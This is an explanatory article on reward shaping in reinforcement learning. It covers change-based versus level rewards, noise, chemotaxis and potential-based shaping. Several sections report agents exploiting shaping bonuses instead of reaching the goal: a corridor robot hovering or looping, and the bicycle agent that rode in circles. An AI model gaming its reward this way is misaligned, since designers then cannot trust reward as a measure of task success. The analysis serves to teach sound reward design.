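# Reward shaping for goal-reaching agents: rewarding changes in distance or intensity, what goes wrong, and potential-based shaping

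## The learning problem and the reasons for adding reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The goal is often a rare event, such as a robot arriving at a charging station, so an agent rewarded only for reaching it may go a very long time without any reward. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, usually for a decrease in the distance to the goal or an increase in the light, sound or scent coming from it. These extra rewards can greatly shorten learning, but they can also teach the agent to circle near the goal to collect them.

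### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, divides the learning problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The move from the old state s to the new state s' is a transition. Transitions can be random, so the same action in the same state sometimes leads to different states. If the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The state therefore has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

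Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the robot's body. They count the motors, the sensors and whatever computes the reward as environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. In this sense, a reward that a robot computes from its own light meter's readings still comes from outside the agent.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

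G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, the same reward one step later adds 0.9, and two steps later it adds 0.81. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as separate runs through a maze. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, which has a value of zero because no reward follows it.

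A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. V(s), without further qualification, means the value of s under an optimal policy, and the action value Q(s, a) means the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The two are tied together by a simple relation, a form of the Bellman equation:

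Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γV(s')], and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

So an agent that has the right Q for every state and action can take the action with the largest Q in its current state, without planning ahead.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered by their distance d to the goal in cell 0. It starts in cell 10, at the far end. At each step it can move one cell closer to the goal, move one cell away or stay where it is, and its moves never fail. There is a wall behind cell 10, so moving away from there leaves the robot in the same cell. The robot gets a task reward R of 1 when it enters the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

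Working backwards from the goal gives the values. From d = 1 the robot can collect the reward on its next step, so V = 1. From d = 2 its best action is to move to d = 1, which earns no reward, so V = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From d = 3 the same reasoning gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and in general V = 0.9^(d−1), which is about 0.387 at the far wall. The action values in cell 3 are 0.81 for moving closer, 0.729 for staying and about 0.656 for moving away. The differences are small, but actions that leave the robot closer to the goal have higher values.

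Under a worse policy, the same cells have lower values. For a robot that picks among its three actions at random, solving the corresponding equations gives values of about 0.63 at d = 1 and about 0.006 at d = 10. The reward at the goal is the same, but the random robot takes so long to reach the goal from d = 10 that discounting removes nearly all of the reward.

In an exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and that shows no improvement however long it trains. One problem is that with γ = 1, escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the robot has no reason to hurry. A discount factor below 1 fixes this, as does a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which they mention as a common choice. A robot can also fail to improve because it has hardly ever escaped.

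### Waiting for the first success

A reward that is zero almost everywhere is a sparse reward. The trouble with it is easiest to see in a particular learning method. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q, usually all zero at the start, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the new state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. In the first episode, until the robot enters the goal, R is 0, the best estimate for the next cell is 0 and the current estimate is 0. The correction is therefore 0, and every entry in the table stays at 0. Moving closer, moving away and staying all have the same estimated value, so the robot can only choose among them at random.

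A robot moving at random takes an average of 165 steps to reach the goal from cell 10, while the shortest route takes 10. Let g(d) be the average number of steps the robot needs to get from cell d to cell d − 1 for the first time. In cell 10 it moves closer with probability 1/3, so g(10) = 3. In any other cell it may also move away and have to come back, which gives g(d) = 3 + g(d + 1). The times for the successive cells are therefore 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30, which add up to 165. The chance of reaching the goal in exactly ten steps is 1 in 59,049. If the designer ends each episode after 50 steps, only about one episode in seven reaches the goal.

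The robot learns little from its first success. When it steps from cell 1 into the goal, Q-learning corrects only the entry for that move. In the next episode, the robot wanders as before until it reaches cell 1, and Q-learning then corrects the entry for the move from cell 2 to cell 1. If α = 1 and the robot always takes the action with the highest estimated value, breaking ties at random, the corrections reach one cell farther from the goal in each episode. The robot needs ten episodes, and 705 steps on average, to learn to walk down the corridor.

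A computer can simulate seven hundred steps almost instantly, and a real robot might manage them in an afternoon, but the ten-cell corridor is about as easy as a sparse-reward problem gets. In a corridor of 100 cells, the first success alone takes 15,150 steps on average, because the time grows with the square of the length. If the corridor has only ten cells but any action other than moving closer sends the robot back to the wall, as a slip in a delicate sequence of movements might, the average is 88,572 steps, and each further cell roughly triples it. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, a paper on animal training, argues more generally that when the space of possible behaviour is large, learning a complex behaviour by unguided exploration is impractical whatever learning rule the animal uses. Sutton and Barto trace this concern to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence,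 who called it the "plateau problem" in 1961.

An alternative to rewarding progress is to reward the agent for visiting states it has seldom visited. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that do this, and a bonus of this kind would soon push the robot out of its end of the corridor. But the bonus contains no information about where the goal is, so in a large open space the robot would have to search nearly everywhere. A designer who can measure the distance to the goal, or the brightness of a lamp on it, already has a good idea of the direction.

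### From animal training to an added term

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner and originally meant training an animal by rewarding successive approximations to the desired behaviour. Skinner described successive approximation in his 1938 book, but according to Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, he first shaped a response by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word to his later article "How to Teach Animals". Sutton and Barto retell his account of teaching a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. Skinner and his colleagues waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. They then rewarded anything faintly like a swipe, at first just looking at the ball, and gradually required closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off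 the walls of the box.

The pigeon's problem was a sparse reward, and Skinner's cure was to keep changing what earned the food. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a dog that learns to fetch slippers: the owner rewards it for going into the closet, later only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up and at last for bringing them. Parr doubts that this constant adjustment is practical or desirable with robots. In reinforcement learning the term has come to cover something more mechanical. The designer writes down a shaping reward F, a number for each transition, and adds it to the task reward, so that the agent learns from R + F in place of R. The formula for F can stay the same from the first episode to the last. (Sutton and Barto remark on the difference between this usage and Skinner's.)

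A shaping reward in this sense leaves the corridor, the moves and the goal unchanged. R is still the measure of success, so a robot that collects a lot of F but never reaches cell 0 has failed. The designer could also help the robot by changing the problem it practises on, for example by starting it in cell 1, then in cell 2, and so on back to the wall, or by removing the cells in the middle.

That last possibility is why Sutton and Barto are wary of adding reward. They argue that the reward should express what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take pieces even when that loses the game. They would rather leave the reward as it is and put the designer's hints into the agent's initial estimates of value. The objection is serious, but how far it applies to a particular shaping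 reward depends on the formula for F.

### Three uses of a measurement

Suppose the robot can measure its closeness to the goal, 10 − d. A designer can reward only success, using the measurement just to detect arrival. A level reward equals the current closeness at each step. A change-based reward equals the current closeness minus the previous closeness. The rewards for a few moves in the corridor are as follows:

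| Move | Success | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| from cell 4 to cell 3 | 0 | 7 | +1 |
| staying in cell 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| from cell 3 to cell 4 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| from cell 1 into the goal | 1 | 10 | +1 |

In practice, a designer would scale down the level or change rewards before adding them to the task reward. Yu and colleagues describe a level reward, the negative of the distance to the goal, as an alternative to the success-only reward, which they call extremely sparse. Level and change rewards are both nonzero at nearly every step, so the table of estimates starts to fill before the robot first reaches the goal. However, the two rewards steer the robot in quite different ways.

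According to Parr, a shaping reward should keep the optimal policy the same and make the problem easier to solve.

Whether F changes which behaviour is best is a question about the MDP, and one can often answer it by hand. Suppose the robot receives a constant bonus c for every step, whatever it does. This bonus can change the best policy even though it favours no action over any other. A robot that never enters the goal collects c for ever, for a return of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, while a robot that steps into the goal from cell 1 gets 1 + c and the episode ends. If c exceeds 1/9, the best policy is to stay out of the goal. A learner that works perfectly will find that policy, and more training will make the robot better at avoiding the goal.

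Whether F speeds up learning depends on both the learner and the task, and it usually takes experiments to find out. This is a separate question from whether F changes which policy is best. A bonus of zero everywhere, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't speed up learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general result that one form of shaping reward, potential-based shaping, preserves the optimal policies. The result doesn't guarantee faster learning, and *Reward shaping*, a chapter of online course notes, warns that such a bonus may lengthen learning as well as shorten it.

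## Rewarding a change in distance or intensity

### Payment for position and payment for progress

Level and change-based rewards can use any sensor reading x(s), such as the brightness of a lamp at the goal. For a move from s to s', the level reward is x(s') and the change-based reward is x(s') − x(s). This plain difference penalizes a retreat as much as it rewards the matching approach. A one-sided bonus omits the penalty, so the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly by circling.

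The level reward goes wrong in the last cell before the goal. Suppose the designer adds 10 − d to the task reward and the robot is in cell 1. Entering the goal earns 10 for closeness and 1 for the task, and the episode ends with a return of 11. Staying in cell 1 earns 9 at every step forever, for a return of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, so the best policy is to hover next to the goal. The designer can fix this by multiplying the level reward by a small enough factor k. Hovering then returns 90k and finishing returns 1 + 10k, so the robot finishes only if k is below 1/80. With γ = 0.99, the limit drops to 1/890.

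Subtracting 10 from every reading gives the negative distance that Yu and colleagues describe. The robot now receives −1 for each step it stays in cell 1, for a return of −10, while entering the goal brings 0 + 1 = 1, so it finishes. It also hurries, because every step outside the goal has a negative reward. But the same negative rewards can lead it to end the episode without reaching the goal. Suppose the wall behind cell 10 is replaced with a pit at d = 11, where a fall ends the episode. Walking from cell 10 to the goal has a return of about −34.5 and falling has a return of −11, so the best policy there is to jump into the pit.

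The change-based reward avoids both mistakes here. Staying in cell 1 earns nothing, and entering the goal earns 1 + 1 = 2. From cell 10, going into the pit returns −1, while walking to the goal returns about 6.9.

It does have a weakness, which shows up without discounting. A robot that walks straight from cell 5 to the goal collects five payments of 1. A robot that first wanders back to cell 8 pays 3 on the way out and regains the 3 on the way in, so it also ends up with 5. In general, the sum of the changes along a route is

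(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

because every reading in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This cancelling is called telescoping. Every undiscounted route from cell 5 to the goal earns 5 in shaping reward, however long it is, and the task reward adds 1 to all of them alike.

As with the task reward alone, it takes discounting or a step cost to make the robot hurry. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 4.10 in shaping reward, a route that begins with a pause earns 3.69 and a route that begins with a step away earns 3.22. With a cost of 0.1 per step and no discounting, the direct route nets 4.5 and the one with a step away nets 4.3. (Discounting also makes the cancellation inexact, and in some tasks the remainder is large enough to change the best policy.)

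The Q-learning robot needed ten episodes and 705 steps with the task reward alone, but it learns much faster with the change-based reward. In cell 10, it still picks at random until it happens to move closer. In cell 9, moving closer again brings +1, staying brings 0, and moving away brings −1, so the robot does not move away a second time. Each cell takes three steps on average, so the first episode takes about 30 steps, and in the second the robot walks straight to the goal. With the level reward 10 − d, the same robot can get stuck almost at once. If it first chooses to stay in cell 9, it receives 1, which is higher than the zeros for the untried actions, so it stays there for good.

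### Reward as a fall in drive

Psychologists had a change-based theory of reward decades before roboticists did. Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into formulas. They describe an animal's internal state H as a list of regulated quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood glucose and body temperature, each with an ideal value h*. The drive is a distance from the ideal state,

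D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are constants that set the shape of the distance. (Setting both to 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance. The paper attributes that to m = n = 1, which actually gives the sum of the absolute deviations.) The reward for an outcome that moves the animal from one internal state to the next is the fall in drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

In corridor terms, D is d and the ideal state is the goal. Keramati and Gutkin then prove a result that ties change-based and level rewards together. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive along a path that ends at the ideal state, where the drive is 0. Collecting the terms of the discounted sum of rewards gives

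(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the largest discounted reward is also the path with the smallest discounted sum of drives. For the direct route from cell 5, the bracket on the right is 4 + 2.7 + 1.62 + 0.729 = 9.049, and 5 − 0.1 × 9.049 gives the 4.10 found above. Among routes that reach the goal, rewarding a fall in distance therefore has the same effect as penalizing distance itself at a tenth of the rate. The equivalence does not extend to routes that end in the pit, because the change-based reward penalizes their final distance in full.

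If γ = 1, the bracket drops out and all paths to the ideal state are equally good, including ones that would kill the animal on the way. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount future rewards. They compare it to a one-hour hill walk between two fixed points in which the walker wants to spend the hour as low as possible. If descending earns a reward and climbing the same height brings an equal penalty, only a walker who prefers early rewards has a reason to go down at once and stay down. However, their argument assumes that reward is a change in drive. An animal that felt the drive itself as a continuous penalty would have reason to hurry even without discounting.

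One old objection to Hull was that animals sometimes act to prevent a need they do not yet have. Rats that repeatedly receive ethanol after a cue begin to warm themselves when the cue appears. In the experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, ethanol at first lowered the rats' temperature, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters left out the ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Warming up early moves a rat away from its ideal state, so an animal that judged each action by its immediate effect on drive would not do it. In the model, the value of an action is the discounted sum of the drive changes over the next 24 hours, and the early loss prevents a bigger one later. For the same reason, a robot that learns from change-based rewards can learn to move away from its goal temporarily.

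Keramati and Gutkin also consider giving very tasty food a fixed extra reward T on top of the fall in drive. In their simulation, an agent that starts 50 units below its ideal state stops eating ordinary food when it reaches that state, but keeps eating past it when the food is tasty and has the same nutritional content. If drive is the squared deviation from the ideal state and each portion adds K units, the agent behaves as if its ideal state were T/(2K) higher. When the agent overshoots and comes back, the rewards for the changes in drive cancel, but the agent keeps the extra reward T.

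### The effect of the measurement scale

To account for the fact that food is worth more to a hungrier animal, Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, which makes the drive rise ever more steeply away from the ideal state. Light does the reverse: its brightness falls off with the square of the distance, so it changes most near the source. The payments for a single step closer are therefore quite different for different measurements:

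| Step | Fall in distance d | Fall in d² | Rise in brightness, 1/d² | Rise in log brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from cell 10 to cell 9 | 1 | 19 | 0.0023 | 0.21 |
| from cell 5 to cell 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.0225 | 0.45 |
| from cell 2 to cell 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

All four measurements reward the same steps, but by different amounts, which matters when the robot has to weigh the shaping reward against something else. Suppose every move carries an energy penalty of 0.01 and staying still carries none. With raw brightness, about three quarters of the total rise between cell 10 and cell 1 comes in the last step, and the reward for approaching is smaller than the penalty in every cell beyond cell 6. The robot can still learn that the later steps make up for the earlier ones, but in those far cells it has to learn this from delayed rewards, which is the difficulty the shaping reward was meant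 to remove.

Taking the logarithm of the brightness makes the rewards much more even. It also removes the effect of the lamp's power. A lamp twice as strong doubles every raw reading, and so doubles every reward based on the change in raw brightness. The logarithm turns that doubling into an added constant, which cancels in the difference between readings, so the robot gets the same reward for the same step under either lamp. With raw brightness, a designer would have to retune the shaping reward if a bulb of different power were installed.

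Neither scale works at the lamp itself, because 1/d² is undefined at d = 0. The designer can avoid this by placing the lamp slightly behind the goal or capping the reading. Distance is still defined there, but the robot needs a map or a positioning system to measure it, while a light sensor costs almost nothing. Brightness can also peak in the wrong place, such as at a reflection, and straight-line distance ignores walls.

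### Noise, saturation and memory

Weak signals are also easy to lose in noise. Suppose the light sensor adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reading. The difference between two readings contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is about 0.014. On the step from cell 10 to cell 9, where the true change is 0.0023, the robot measures a fall in brightness about 43% of the time and is penalized for moving toward the light. This happens about 6% of the time from cell 5 to cell 4, and almost never from cell 2 to cell 1. Taking the logarithm of the readings does not help, because it preserves their order. Averaging a hundred readings in each cell reduces the error rate at the far end to about 5%, but the robot then spends most of its time measuring.

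Noise does less damage over a whole episode than you might expect from these figures. Every reading except the first and last enters the sum of changes twice, with opposite signs, so without discounting its error cancels and only the errors in the first and last readings remain. The errors cancel only if the reward counts falls as well as rises. A bonus for rises alone would reward a motionless robot whenever noise raised the reading.

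Real sensors also have a limited range. If this one cannot register a brightness below 0.02, cells 8, 9 and 10 look equally dark and the robot gets no guidance there. If it saturates at 0.25, the reading from cell 2, the reward is zero for moving from cell 2 to cell 1 and also for moving back.

Finally, to compute a change, the program has to store one number, the previous reading, and clear it between episodes. Suppose the robot finishes an episode with a closeness of 10 and an assistant carries it back to the wall. If the program doesn't clear the old reading, it will penalize the robot by 10 on its first step, for a retreat the robot didn't make.

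### Climbing by comparison over time

A robot can follow a rising signal without learning anything. For example, it can repeat its last action if that action raised the reading, and otherwise pick one of the three actions at random. Starting from cell 10, it needs three steps on average to find the right direction and then nine more to cover the remaining cells. The total is 12 steps on average, compared with 165 for a robot that always moves at random.

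Bacteria move towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis, in much the same way. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the biologist Howard Berg and others showed conclusively that *E. coli* compares concentrations over time as it swims, rather than between its front and its back. It has six to eight rotating filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot, which leaves it facing a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives averages of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 seconds for a tumble when no attractant is present. An average run covers 35 micrometres, and in a thin liquid the average change of direction between runs is 68°.

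The cell cannot control its new heading, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising. Runs in a good direction therefore last longer, though not by much. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* reports on 23 individually tracked cells of *Salmonella*, which swims in the same way. Their runs up the gradient were only slightly longer than their runs down it, and some cells showed no difference, whereas earlier studies that pooled many cells had found a ratio of about 1.5. Even a ratio of 1.5 is a weak preference, but it would let a cell that swam directly up and down the gradient, with equal numbers of runs each way, climb at a fifth of its swimming speed.

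*E. coli* also handles the sensor problems of the previous pages' robot in ways an engineer might copy. When the concentration stops changing, the cell's tumbling rate returns to its usual value, whether the cell is in a rich patch or a poor one. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* describes this as perfect adaptation, which means the cell responds only to differences in concentration, not to its absolute level. While an attractant persists, the cell chemically modifies its receptors to make them less sensitive. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that this keeps the response from saturating over a wide range of concentrations and makes it follow the logarithm of the signal.

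In effect, the bacterium uses the last column of the table. A rise from 10 to 11 units produces the same response as a rise from 100 to 110. According to *Predicting Chemical Environments of Bacteria from Receptor Signaling*, this rule should hold only in two ranges of concentration, one for each of the cell's two main receptor types. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, swim towards oxygen, and *Aerotaxis in the closest relatives of animals* concludes that they too sense it logarithmically. The paper points out that this lets a cell react to small gradients where there is little oxygen and still find its way along large ones.

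To reduce noise, the cell averages its measurements over about a tenth of a second. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* calculates that this much averaging is necessary and sufficient for the shallowest gradients that *E. coli* can follow, in which the concentration changes over a length of about a centimetre. Averaging for much longer would be a problem because random buffeting by water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90° in 10 seconds. A comparison with a reading that old would give little information about the direction in which the cell is now heading.

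A bacterium steers by the change in concentration and then discards it, whereas a reinforcement learner uses the change to correct its estimates. Once these estimates are good, the learner can find the goal with the sensor switched off. It can also cross a dip in the signal to reach a higher peak, as the rats did with their temperature. The corridor robot's rule would make the robot turn back at the edge of the dip.

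### Progress estimators on foraging robots

In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) tried change-based rewards on real robots. Groups of up to four wheeled robots with grippers had to learn to collect pucks and bring them to a home region. The robots could already grasp a puck, drop it at home and avoid obstacles. They had to learn when to use each of four other ready-made behaviours: wandering, going home, moving away from other robots, and resting. Each robot distinguished sixteen conditions, based on whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night according to its internal clock. With four behaviours for each condition, the table to learn had 64 entries.

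Matarić rewarded the robots for events such as grasping a puck or dropping it at home, and penalised them for dropping it elsewhere. She also added two "progress estimators". The first was active while a robot was carrying a puck, and gave a positive reward if the robot got nearer to home, a negative reward if it got farther away, and zero if the distance stayed the same. The second was active when another robot was close by, and rewarded an increase in the distance between the two robots and penalised anything else. If a behaviour made no progress for a fixed time, the estimator ended it and the robot tried another.

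Her main example of why this should help is a robot that wanders while carrying a puck and enters the home region by accident. If the robot is rewarded only for delivery, it will learn that wandering is a good way to get home. The progress estimator also penalizes wandering each time it leads the robot away from home, and it rewards the robot steadily for going home.

She ran 20 trials of 15 minutes each with three different set-ups, and scored the robots by how much of their table matched a policy she had worked out by hand. Robots rewarded only for delivering a puck learned at most a third of the policy. Rewards for several events raised this to at least half, with an average of about 60%, and the progress estimators raised it to at least two thirds.

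The comparison with the delivery-only robots is hard to interpret because those robots also used a different algorithm, Q-learning, while the others added up the rewards received for each behaviour in each condition. The robots with and without progress estimators did share an algorithm, so that comparison is more informative. But the estimators also interrupted unsuccessful behaviours, which Matarić credits with improving exploration, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean more pucks delivered. When a robot without a puck met another robot, for example, wandering off or going home often worked as well as the response scored as correct.

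The details of what the robots learned fit the explanation better than the totals do. They quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, when the homing estimator was active. They were slower to learn how to find pucks, for which there was no measure of progress, and there the values tended to oscillate at first. This was in spite of considerable noise. The robots located themselves with ultrasound and radio, and transmission delays often made their estimates of position wrong, but the conditions that involved carrying a puck still converged fast. (Matarić did discard runs with persistent sensor failures.)

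### Simulated tasks and learned signals

Many standard simulation tasks now use change-based rewards, often without calling them that. For the walker in Gym-MuJoCo, a widely used set of simulated bodies, Yu and colleagues list a reward made up of survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. The forward component is the distance covered during a step divided by the length of the step, so it is based on a change in position. The survival component is a constant bonus per step. This kind of bonus kept the corridor robot out of the goal, but it does no such harm here because the walker has no goal to enter and can end the episode early only by falling over. PyBullet, another physics simulator, has walking robots with a target to reach, and rewards them for decreases in their distance to it.

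LunarLander, a simulated landing task that many beginners use, applies the same idea to several measurements at once. Its score goes down with the craft's distance from the landing pad, its speed and its tilt, and goes up by 10 for each leg that touches the ground. The shaping reward is the change in this score between steps, so the agent loses the 10 points if a leg lifts off again. The program also subtracts a little for fuel, gives 100 for coming to rest and −100 for a crash, and clears the stored score at the start of each episode.

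In point-goal navigation, an agent in a simulated building has to reach a given position. The standard reward in the Habitat simulator is the reduction in distance to the goal at each step, minus a small penalty per step, plus a bonus for success. Distance is measured along the shortest path around the walls. The simulator can compute this easily from its complete map, but a robot in an unfamiliar building cannot.

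A robot without a map might learn from experience which sensor readings mean that a goal is near. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, give the example of a robot that has to find the heat source in one building after another. It can't use what it learns about one building's rooms in the next, but its temperature gauge works in every building, so it could eventually learn to treat a high temperature as a sign that the heat source is close.

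In the test, an agent had to steer a simulated rod past obstacles until its tip touched a target. Five beacons each gave off a signal that weakened with the square of the distance, and the agent did not know which signals mattered. In one version, one beacon stood on the target and the other four at random places. After practising on a grid 10 or 15 squares wide, the agent fitted a formula that predicted a state's value from its five signal strengths. On a grid 40 squares wide, it then used the formula to estimate the initial value of each new state it encountered. Sutton and Barto recommend something similar in place of extra reward, but here the agent learns the initial estimates itself.

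Training on just one practice grid significantly reduced the number of steps the agent needed to find the target for the first time. Agents did even better when three beacons stood to the left of, above and to the right of the target, with none on the target itself, although the relation between signals and value was then harder to learn. A formula with squared terms had no clear advantage over a linear one in either arrangement. Practice helped mostly in the first few episodes on the large grid. After that, agents with learned estimates took slightly longer to settle on a good route than agents whose estimates all started at zero. Konidaris and Barto suggest that the agents with learned estimates first had to unlearn some overly optimistic predictions.

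## Loops: paying for approach and not charging for retreat

A one-sided bonus rewards a rise in the measurement and ignores a fall:

F = k × max(0, x(s') − x(s))

Here x is the measurement, which increases as the robot gets closer to the goal, and k sets the size of the bonus. In the corridor, x is the closeness 10 − d. With k = 0.1, the robot gets 0.1 for each cell it moves toward the goal and nothing for staying or stepping away.

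### What a loop earns

On any route that ends where it began, the measurement returns to its starting value, so its rises and its falls must add up to the same amount, U. The bonus counts only the rises, so the loop earns kU. This is more than zero unless the measurement stays constant throughout, and the robot can repeat the loop indefinitely. Parr suggests checking, in the undiscounted case, that F adds up to zero over every cycle of states. The one-sided bonus fails this test on every cycle along which the measurement varies.

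Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 1 and γ is 0.99. If it steps away to cell 2 and back for ever, it gets 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and so on, for a return of 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99²) = 4.975. Entering the goal brings the last bonus of 0.1 and the task reward of 1, and then the episode ends. The goal would have to pay more than about 4.87 to make finishing worthwhile. The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor:

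| Discount factor γ | Return from looping for ever | Goal reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 4.97 | 4.87 |
| 0.999 | 49.97 | 49.87 |
| 1 | unlimited | no amount is enough |

With γ = 0.9, the robot would finish for a task reward of 1, so a designer who tests the bonus with a low γ may not notice a problem. With γ = 0.99, the best policy from the far wall is to walk straight to cell 1, collecting 0.1 at each step, and then step back and forth next to the goal. This policy has a return of about 5.41, compared with 1.87 for walking to the goal and finishing.

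If the bonus depends on raw brightness, the reward per lap also depends on where the loop is. A lap between cells 1 and 2, close to the lamp, earns 0.75k, about 320 times the 0.0023k earned by a lap between cells 9 and 10, at the far wall.

A robot that is still learning can get stuck in a much worse loop than the best one. This can happen to the Q-learning robot from before, whose estimates all start at zero and which always takes the action with the highest estimate. It starts in cell 10 and at some point steps to cell 9, which raises its estimate for that move above zero. Its estimates in cell 9 are still all zero, so it picks an action at random. If it steps away before it has tried stepping closer, Q-learning gives that move a positive estimate too, because it leads back to cell 10, where one move already has a positive estimate. Stepping closer from cell 9 still has an estimate of zero,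 so the robot shuttles between cells 9 and 10 forever.

The robot has a one-half chance of getting caught in a loop at each of the nine cells from 9 to 1, so its chance of reaching the goal is 1 in 512. The size of the goal reward makes no difference, because a robot that gets caught never receives it. With the plain difference, the same robot reached the goal after about 30 steps. Real learners also take some random actions, so they can eventually escape if the goal is worth more than the loop. In a 2026 trial in MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds, the agent learned the task in none of 20 runs with a one-sided bonus.

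### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known loop of this kind comes from a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent two tasks, keeping the bicycle upright and riding it to a goal. At each time step, the agent received five numbers describing the position and motion of the handlebars and the lean of the bicycle. It then chose one of nine combinations of turning the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight. A network with 3,456 inputs stored its value estimates. Randløv and Alstrøm considered balancing learned once the agent stayed up for 1,000 seconds.

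The learning method was Sarsa(λ). It works like Q-learning, except that it corrects each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next rather than the best one available. The number λ controls how far each correction spreads back over earlier steps. This helps with a bicycle because the mistake that causes a fall often comes well before the fall.

In their first experiments on riding to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They concluded that their reward function had rewarded this circling, and added that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle.

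Suppose the bonus is proportional to the metres of approach, with no penalty for retreat, and the agent rides in a circle of radius r with the goal outside it. On each lap, the distance to the goal falls by 2r and rises by 2r, so the agent is rewarded for 2r metres of approach for every 2πr metres ridden. A lap with a radius of 20 metres earns as much as riding 40 metres straight towards the goal, and one with a radius of 50 metres earns as much as riding 100. Per metre ridden, both earn 1/π, or about 32%, of what riding straight at the goal would earn. This fraction doesn't depend on the radius, so on this assumption the agent has no reward-based reason to prefer one size of circle, and the bicycle's stability could determine the size instead. A circle centred on the goal would earn nothing, because the distance would never change.

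So circling at the start was probably a poor policy even under the faulty reward. An agent that rode straight towards the goal and circled near it would have collected more reward. The bicycle agent seems to have got stuck, like the corridor robot that shuttles between cells 9 and 10, because circling earned reward and the agent discovered this before it found anything better.

Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation suggests a fix, which is to penalize the agent for driving away from the target as well as reward it for approaching. *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model* (Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1998 agent eventually steered to a target 1,000 metres away, using shaping and two separate networks.

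Toryn Klassen quoted the passage about the circles in a 2016 lecture in Toronto on the paper by Ng and colleagues, and worked through a small version of the problem. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. The move into the goal earns a reward of 100, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1, so each lap between two neighbouring positions gains 1. The goal reward, however large, doesn't make it better to stop looping, because without discounting it is worth just as much after another lap. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, a lap earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before either change.

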